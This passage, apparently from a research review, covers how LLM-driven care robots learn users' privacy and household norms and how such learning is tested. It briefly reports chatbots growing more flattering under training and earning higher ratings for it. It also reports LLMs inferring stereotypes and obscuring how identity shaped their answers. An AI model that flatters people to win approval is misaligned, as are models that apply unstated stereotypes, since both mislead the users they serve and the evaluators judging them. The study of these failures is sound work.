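| LLM that summarises the examples first | 91.2% |
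| LLM using a summary written by a person | 97.5% |

Examples doubled the accuracy, so the LLM wasn't relying on common sense alone. In eight real-world scenarios, the robot put away 85.0% of 240 objects correctly. Its failures came from finding, recognising and handling objects. Once the robot had located and categorised an object, the LLM always chose the right place.

These examples were unusually helpful because they were consistent and deliberate, there were two for every possible place, and nobody gave them in a bad mood or to please the robot. In a survey, 40 people preferred the summary method's placements 46.9% of the time and the matching method's 19.1% of the time, and had no preference otherwise. But they judged how well the placements fitted preferences the researchers had given them, so the survey doesn't show that the robot could learn the participants' own preferences.

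Even in these tests, some rules had the wrong scope. Older LLMs were more likely to list the example objects instead of generalizing, which made their rules too narrow. One of them placed 84.1% of the example objects correctly but only 75.7% of the new ones. The matching method often used the wrong criterion. It usually sorted by object type, so it could put dress trousers with sweatpants when the user wanted formal and casual clothes kept apart.

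Sometimes a person's examples fit more than one rule. The LLM without a summary put black socks in the drawer, which counted as an error because dark clothes belonged in the closet. But a person who keeps all socks in the drawer and sorts only shirts by colour would have given the same four examples. The robot can't work out which rule the person has by reasoning more about those examples, but it can find out by asking one question about black socks.

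In a later test using Hyk and Saisubramanian's house-tidying task, TidyBot matched the simulated user's wishes in fewer than half of its decisions. This doesn't refute the earlier 91.2% result, because the task was different, but it shows that success with a few examples depends heavily on the task.

Pieter's norms are harder to learn from examples than what belongs in a drawer. Examples of what the robot may tell the nurse don't show what it must keep from his friends. Mistakes are also harder to correct, because Pieter can move a misplaced sock but can't undo the robot telling a guest his diagnosis. An error rate of 9% would therefore be far too high for his secrets, even though it would be tolerable for laundry.

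### Gaps filled from stereotypes

If neither a statement nor an example covers a case, an LLM may guess from what its training text associates with people like Joan. Such a stereotype can influence the robot's behaviour without appearing in the user model. Defaults taken from similar users are also guesses, but the robot can label them as defaults and show Joan where they came from.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested whether three small LLMs infer a user's demographic group from their interests. They constructed 14,000 conversations about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits. They then used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to find out which group the model associated with the user. In conversations about interests stereotypically linked to Asian people, the probe for Google's Gemma 2 classified the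 user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% in neutral conversations. For Meta's Llama 3.1, the figures were 24.6% and zero.

Models sometimes made these guesses even when users stated their identity. When users gave their gender and then discussed interests associated with another gender, the probe indicated that Llama had the wrong gender for them up to 38.6% of the time. Pushing the model's internal activity towards the stated identity largely corrected such errors. When users hadn't stated an identity, pushing the internal activity towards "no information" generally didn't help, and the models' answers mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

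Asking a model what it has assumed about a user is a poor check. When users asked about their own race, age or gender after a stereotypical conversation, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. But when a user asked for a story about a festival from "my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) also found that chatbots gave racially stereotyped recommendations and obscured the influence of identity when users asked about it.

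How a person speaks can matter as well as who they are. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three LLMs, including GPT-5.2. They varied cues that should not have affected the advice, signalling that a user was Black or White through a first name, earlier conversations or an explicit label, and also rewriting requests in African American Vernacular English.

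For each cue, the researchers measured how adding it to a request changed the models' answers. The changes for Black and White users were very similar when the type of cue was the same, with an average correlation of 0.98. When different types of cue signalled the same group, the correlation was only 0.66, and dialect agreed least with the other cues, at about 0.49. So the models responded more to the type of cue than to the group. A robot could therefore treat Joan differently when she speaks in dialect, even if it has no consistent belief about people from her background. However, the models answered only with a number or a yes or no, and the researchers didn't ask them to infer preferences.

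Speech LLMs, which process a recording directly, can also detect a speaker's age and gender. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) had eight of these models choose between a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped continuation of what a speaker had said. Adding a written note that the speaker was elderly raised the share of stereotyped choices by 20.1 percentage points on average. The increase was 9.2 points for young speakers, 4.7 for women and 3.4 for men.

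The note had more effect than the voice. One model, Qwen3-Omni, identified 88.1% of elderly voices as elderly when asked. But it chose the stereotype only 53.1% of the time with the voice alone, compared with 85.3% with the written note. If this carries over to robots, writing "Joan, 78" in a user model could do more harm than letting the robot hear her. A designer should keep her age out of the LLM's instructions unless the task needs it.

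The models also adapted poorly when the researchers asked them to. Given descriptions of how to answer a child and an adult, they tended to answer spoken questions in the style meant for a child, whoever was speaking. An older person could easily find this patronising. Ambilduke and colleagues suggest that training on speech favours a conversational tone. They used synthetic voices in these tests, so results might differ with real speakers.

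In *Encoding Inequity*, Korpan (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o to describe itself as a caregiving robot for people with 138 different labels, such as "person with dementia". Its sentences averaged about 17 words for age or disability labels and 19 for gender, sexuality, race or nationality labels. It also described robots for disabled people in less positive language. Some differences may be reasonable, since the age labels included infants and a person with dementia may need different care. The study analysed written descriptions rather than a robot's behaviour.

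Stereotypes are especially hard to correct because they can determine what the robot asks. If it assumes that Joan can't follow complicated explanations, it will never offer her one, so it will never find out that she wanted it. We have seen that LLMs over-apply preferences that users have, and when they stereotype, they may also apply preferences that nobody expressed. The best check is to require a source for every entry in the user model, which must be something Joan said or did. If the robot can't find one, it should ask her.

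### When adapting changes the preference

If the robot makes a wrong guess, acts on it for a year and then asks Joan whether she is happy, she may say yes because she has got used to it. Franklin and Ashton argue that this is a general problem for robots that learn preferences. When a robot adapts to what a person seems to want, it changes how the person behaves. People form preferences partly from what they do, so the robot also changes the preferences it was trying to learn.

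In *Responsible Personalisation*, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) think the risk is greater with robots than with other technology because a robot's physical presence gives it more influence. They cite evidence that people are more likely to follow instructions from a robot than from a tablet. They also describe an experiment in which a personalised robot tutor produced larger learning gains than personalised tutors that were only a voice or an image on a screen. The evidence on trust is more mixed, with some studies they cite finding no difference between robots and virtual characters or smart speakers.

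These experiments support the claim that robots influence people, but they measured compliance, learning or opinions of the robot, not whether a robot's adaptation gave people lasting new preferences. Franklin and Ashton also go too far when they conclude that any change in behaviour caused by a robot produces new preferences. Joan could take her pills on time for a year because of the reminders and dislike them as much as ever.

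Still, if the robot may have influenced Joan's answer, her agreement is weaker evidence that it guessed correctly. Say the robot started to read out her plans at breakfast, with an even chance that she wanted this. If she did, she will approve with probability 0.95. If she didn't, she might approve with probability 0.3 in the first week but 0.8 after a year of getting used to it. Approval in the first week then raises the probability that the guess was right to

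$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.3} = 0.76$$

while the same approval after a year raises it only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.8) = 0.54.

If Joan now likes hearing her plans, the robot should keep reading them to her. But it shouldn't treat her approval as proof that its original guess was right, or as a reason to make similar guesses about other people. To get better evidence, it can ask before it adapts and keep the answer for comparison. Later it could offer her a week without the reading and then ask which she prefers. A week may not undo a year's habit, but it would give her a real alternative to compare.

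### Safeguards

Restating a rule catches many mistakes, but the first group in the Berka study found the constant confirmations slow and annoying. The robot should save careful restatements for rules that matter and word them so that a mistake is easy to notice. Joan has to think more to answer "I won't tell your sister about the pills. Who else shouldn't know?" than to answer "Is that correct?" If she actually said that her sister may know, the first wording gives her a reason to correct the robot.

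To check the scope of a rule, the robot should ask about a case where the rules it is considering give different answers. Suppose Pieter's "company" could mean all visitors or only people who don't know about his illness. The robot should ask about an old friend who knows, because only the first rule would forbid the announcement. Asking about a stranger wouldn't help, because both rules would forbid it.

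Inferred rules should also expire. A rule inferred from a refusal during a toothache could lapse the next morning, and one guessed from a few weeks' behaviour could lapse after a month unless new evidence supports it. LLMs often fail to notice that a preference is outdated, and expiry limits the resulting damage. Prohibitions Pieter stated himself should stay in force until he removes them.

Finally, the robot should demand more evidence when a mistake would cost more. Let *p* be the probability that Joan dislikes a reminder, *C*ₛ the cost of stopping one she wants, and *C*ₖ the cost of keeping one she dislikes. Without an instruction from her, the robot should stop only if

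$$p > \frac{C_s}{C_s + C_k}$$

If the reminder is about watering the plants, wrongly stopping it and wrongly continuing it might be equally harmful. The threshold is then 0.5, and with the earlier numbers, refusals on three separate days would be enough to reach it. For heart medicine, wrongly stopping the reminder might be nine times as harmful as wrongly continuing it. The threshold then rises to 0.9, which would take refusals on seven separate days. The robot should ask Joan what is wrong long before then.

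The same reasoning favours silence about secrets. One ambiguous remark from Pieter is enough reason for the robot to keep quiet about his pills until it can ask him. It should have his clear permission before mentioning them to guests.

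## Testing whether the robot has learned the right norms

Even with these safeguards, Pieter's robot may have learned the wrong norms. He could still be happy with it after a month, because it is quiet by default or because he enjoys having a robot. A proper test therefore compares what the robot predicts he will allow with what he does allow.

### Held-out decisions and a default to beat

Suppose a researcher describes 20 new situations to Pieter, such as a neighbour dropping in at eight, and asks what the robot may do in each. Before he answers, the robot predicts his decisions from their earlier conversations. It gets 18 right, or 90%, but with only 20 decisions, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from roughly 70% to 97%.

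A robot that had never spoken to Pieter might also have done well. If a robot with only default norms gets 16 decisions right, personalisation has added two correct decisions. The personalised robot may have corrected two of the default robot's four mistakes and changed nothing else. Or it may have corrected all four and made two new mistakes, perhaps by inventing rules that Pieter doesn't have. Researchers should therefore report corrections and new mistakes separately.

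Pieter's 20 answers also can't rule out luck. If the two robots were equally good, each decision that only one of them got right would be like a coin toss, and the personalised robot would be right on two out of two a quarter of the time. To meet the usual standard of statistical significance, it would have to be right on at least six out of six, but the default made only four mistakes for it to correct. The researcher needs more people, or more situations in which people depart from the default.

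The situations have to be new to the robot as well. If Pieter has already told it that the nurse may hear about his pills, a question about the nurse tests only the robot's memory. He also shouldn't see the robot's prediction before he decides, since he might agree with it to be polite. The adults with paralysis who approved their robot's settings, for example, were judging a finished proposal.

The default should be a good one, because a poor one makes any personalisation look effective. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited back 530 people who had rated chatbot replies two years earlier. Each person talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which:

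- an ordinary LLM
- the same LLM with extra training on everybody's old ratings pooled together
- the same LLM with training that also took account of whose ratings they were
- an LLM with a written description of the person in its instructions

On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the individually trained chatbot 5.8 points higher than the ordinary one. But they rated the chatbot trained on pooled ratings 4.3 points higher than the ordinary one, so about three quarters of the apparent benefit of personalisation came from a better default. The chatbot with the written description did worse than the ordinary one, largely because its replies were shorter.

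The experiment also gives a reason to test the robot's decisions instead of relying on ratings. The extra training made the chatbots more flattering, and people rated flattering replies higher even after the analysis controlled for length. A robot could earn good ratings from Pieter by flattering him, without learning any of his rules.

### How consistent people are

A robot can't predict Pieter's answers perfectly if he would answer differently next week. Researchers measure people's consistency by asking them the same questions again, often after two weeks, and counting how often their answers match.

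People can be inconsistent about moral choices. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Every session included the same six pairs, with the details reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers differed from the person's usual choice 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. Answers were less stable for pairs that involved more trade-offs.

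Researchers often treat retest agreement as the ceiling for any prediction, but a good robot can score somewhat above it. Suppose Pieter gives his usual answer to a yes-or-no question with probability *q* = 0.8, independently each time. The probability that two of his answers match is

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68$$

A robot that always predicts his usual answer is right 80% of the time. This is more accurate than using his earlier answer as the prediction, because that answer was sometimes unusual. A robot can therefore score a little above the retest figure, but a score far above it is a reason to check the test.

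A person may change an answer by mistake or because they have changed their mind. Some of Keswani and colleagues' participants seemed to settle on a simpler way of deciding as the sessions went on, while others varied without any pattern. A robot should follow a change of mind but ignore a lapse of attention, and choices alone don't show which one happened. If Pieter changes an answer on the retest, the researcher should ask him whether he meant to.

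People's general wishes may last longer than their answers to hard cases. Kirk and colleagues showed people what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This was an easier test than a blind retest, because people only had to approve their old words. When they were allowed to edit those words, 47% did, though most changed little.

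### The PACE experiment

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, tested a short interview with a physical robot and compared the result with people's own answers. The robot was Ameca, a humanoid with an expressive face, and 25 people aged 21 to 54 took part. The experiment went as follows:

1. Participants answered questions about their social attitudes and personality, played economic games and chose what to do in social dilemmas. They did all this twice, two weeks apart.
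2. Ameca interviewed each person for four and a half minutes. It asked five fixed questions, such as what project they were proud of and how they would define success, and added about one follow-up question on average.
3. An LLM turned the transcript into a persona file that listed the person's traits, values, motivations and typical reactions. The system then compiled this file into a prompt for the robot.
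4. The robot's LLM took the same tests as the participant, answering in the first person.
5. Participants also tried two versions of the robot in a ten-minute planning task, such as organising an academic conference. One version used the persona, and the other had a generic prompt to be polite and helpful.

The table compares the two versions' answers with the participants' own. The Big Five are the personality traits that psychologists most often measure: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

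| Test | Generic prompt | PACE persona | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same choice in social dilemmas | 73.3% | 94.7% | 0.001 |
| Same answer on social attitudes | 80% | 88% | 0.097 |
| Same yes-or-no choice in an economic game | 88% | 84% | 0.317 |
| Average error on amounts of money | 1.80 | 0.44 | <0.001 |
| Correlation with Big Five traits | 0.389 | 0.939 | <0.001 |

The improvement on attitudes could be due to chance. The difference on the yes-or-no choice amounts to one person out of 25.

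After the planning task, participants rated the persona version higher on every measure. On a scale from 1 to 5, it scored 4.18 for trust, compared with 3.52 for the generic version. It also scored 4.32 against 3.35 for having a consistent persona, and 4.41 against 3.08 for personal relevance.

### Resembling a person and treating them well

PACE makes the robot resemble its user, but people don't always want a robot like themselves. Pieter may be blunt and still want a gentle robot. He may also gossip about his friends' illnesses but forbid the robot to mention his own, and a robot that copied him accurately would break that rule.

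In one of the five questions, Ameca asked for something like a norm, namely what behaviour from a teammate the person absolutely couldn't tolerate. A robot could record the answer as something it must not do, but PACE used it to infer how agreeable the person was and how they reacted to conflict. None of the reported tests checked whether the robot avoided the behaviour.

The ratings also don't show that the robot suited each individual participant. Ameca never used another participant's persona in any condition, so any detailed persona might have made it seem more consistent and human than a generic prompt did. Participants also complained that the generic version made exaggerated faces that didn't fit the conversation. Fixing the faces could have raised its ratings without any knowledge of the user.

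A better experiment would add one version with a stranger's persona and another based on how people say they want the robot to behave. It should keep the generic version, because a stranger's persona, like the random values in Saveur's experiment, may be worse than none. If people preferred their own persona to a stranger's, the interview would have captured something personal. If they liked the version based on their stated wishes even more, making the robot resemble them would be the wrong goal.

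### Comparison with two-hour interviews

PACE's personality scores look remarkable beside those from a much larger study. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. An LLM then read each transcript and answered questionnaires as that person. Both studies used the same 44-item personality questionnaire:

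| Prediction of Big Five traits | Correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues: random answers | – | 0.95 |
| Park and colleagues: the sample average for everyone | – | 0.65 |
| Park and colleagues: LLM with the interview | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Park and colleagues: LLM with the interview and survey answers | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Park and colleagues: people's own answers two weeks later | 0.95 | 0.30 |
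| Li and colleagues: generic prompt | 0.389 | 1.220 |
| Li and colleagues: PACE persona | 0.939 | 0.128 |

The generic prompt had a larger error than random answers had in the bigger study. This isn't surprising, since the LLM was responding as a polite assistant and not predicting anyone's scores, but it made the prompt a weak baseline. Guessing the average participant's scores would have been a fairer one.

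After less than five minutes of conversation, PACE's error was 0.128, which is surprisingly small. Park and colleagues' participants had an error of 0.30, more than twice as large, when reproducing their own scores. Part of this difference could be legitimate, because a prediction can avoid the noise in a person's earlier answers. If both sets of answers are equally noisy, a perfect estimate of someone's long-run score would have an error of about 0.30/√2 = 0.21. Averaging the person's two sets of answers would reduce this to 0.15, still above PACE's error. Either the 25 participants were unusually consistent, or something else about the test made it easier. Li and colleagues collected retest answers that would help settle this, but they report no figure for them.

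Short interviews can still be useful. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript, the correlation with people's traits fell only from 0.83 to 0.80. This is encouraging for a robot that can't question Joan for two hours, but it doesn't explain how PACE could do better than the whole interview.

Park and colleagues' results on social attitudes also show how a retest figure can flatter a system. People often quote an earlier result from this research as 85% accuracy. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, the figure means 85% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers. In the revised study, the LLM with the interview got 69.4% of answers right and people matched themselves 79.5% of the time. But always guessing the most common answer got 59.3%, which is already 75% of the retest figure. It's more informative to ask how much of the distance between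 the default and the retest the interview covered:

$$\frac{69.4 - 59.3}{79.5 - 59.3} = 0.50$$

By this measure, the interview gave the LLM half of what it could have learned. Adding survey answers raised the share to two thirds.

The interviews didn't help the LLM predict what people did in games with real money. Its average error with the interview was 0.28, the same as from guessing the average choice. A test of Pieter's robot should therefore include some decisions with consequences, such as whether he lets it speak during an actual visit.

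### What simulated users can establish

Testing with real people takes money and time, and keeping records of what they say raises privacy concerns. *COPE* (2026) gives these reasons for testing a personalisation method on simulated users over 51 interactions and leaving real users for later. Simulated users also make answers easier to check, because the researcher wrote their preferences and so knows the right answers. Olson and colleagues relied on this when they tested SocialBot on artificial dialogues.

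Simulated users can also help to compare methods. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant from a written profile. Averaged over all participants, the simulated users' preferences among the four chatbots correlated at 0.98 with those of the real people. But they picked the same favourite as the person they were playing only 32% of the time, when guessing would have achieved 25%. When GPT-4o could read the person's real conversations, it matched the favourite 40% of the time. (People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.)

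With access to the real conversations, GPT-4o also reversed the order of the two best chatbots, ranking the one trained on pooled ratings above the individually trained one. So it was wrong about the only comparison that measured the benefit of individual training. A simulated Pieter might help a designer discard a bad interview method, but it's poor evidence about what Pieter wants.

Simulated users are often too easy to deal with. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 LLMs play customers of the same automated service agent. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The LLMs tended to supply every detail at once and to stay polite when something went wrong. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

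More capable LLMs weren't reliably better at imitating people, and LLMs may also be poor judges of whether a person is satisfied. GPT-5.1 rated the service agent as considerably more human-like than people did. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four LLM judges predicted real users' satisfaction with personalised research reports no better than always guessing the more common verdict would have.

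Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the conclusions hold. For personal norms, the human tests should include people whose rules differ from the default, since an LLM playing a typical user is least likely to represent them.

### Weeks and months with a robot

Real people can also give misleading results if they meet the robot only once. *The robot that stayed* describes a nine-week trial in an elementary school, where children were at first extremely excited about a humanoid robot. Their spontaneous play with it declined, and by the eighth week they treated it as a normal member of the class. Someone delighted with a new robot may overlook behavior that will annoy them in the third month.

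Most experiments are too short to detect this. A review cited in *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* found that only 5 of 96 studies of people and robots included more than one interaction per user. Short experiments can also leave no time for learning, so SONAR's designers switched off its adaptation when they tested it with people.

*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) describes a longer study, in which some residents of care homes in England and Japan spent up to 18 hours over two weeks with a humanoid robot called Pepper. Pepper talked with them about subjects such as football and music, and remembered what they liked. Thirty-three residents completed the trial, including a group that received only their usual care.

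One version of Pepper started with information about the resident's culture and extended what it learned to related subjects. If a resident liked sumo wrestling, the robot guessed that they might enjoy other parts of Japanese culture. The other version started with more general guesses and remembered answers without extending them. Residents who had the culturally informed robot improved significantly more in emotional wellbeing than those who received usual care, but not in loneliness.

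Those outcomes don't show whether the guess based on sumo was right. A resident may feel better because the robot keeps them company, even if it keeps suggesting the wrong music. Comparing the two robots wouldn't isolate the benefit of learning either, because both adapted to the resident in the second week.

In *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children With Autism*, Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues (2019) placed a robot in the homes of 17 autistic children aged three to seven for about a month. The robot adjusted its feedback and the difficulty of maths games to each child, and every child improved. It was adapting to the children's ability, which it could check by marking their answers. A robot can't check in the same way whether a child wants to hear praise in front of a brother, because it has no correct answer to look up.

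Other long studies have focused on whether people can and will use the robot. *Co-STAR* (2026) reports 31 sessions of mental exercises over one week in nine homes of people with dementia, with high usability ratings. *Social robot for older adults with cognitive decline* describes a conversation robot that spent six months with one person. Researchers monitored how well it worked and later asked whether the person accepted it. These studies are necessary first steps, since a robot that breaks down or goes unused can't learn anything, but they don't show whether what a robot learns about someone stays correct.

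To test whether a robot has learned residents' norms, researchers running a care-home trial could describe ten new situations to each resident at the end of each week and ask what the robot should be allowed to do in each. They could then compare the answers with predictions from the default norms, the robot's current user model and a copy of the user model from the first week. If the current model predicted the answers no better than the first-week copy, the test would have detected no benefit from the later conversations. If the first-week copy's predictions got worse over time, the residents' wishes or circumstances would probably have changed.

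Real incidents would be harder to collect because Pieter has few guests. Researchers would have to study many households and combine the few incidents from each with described situations.
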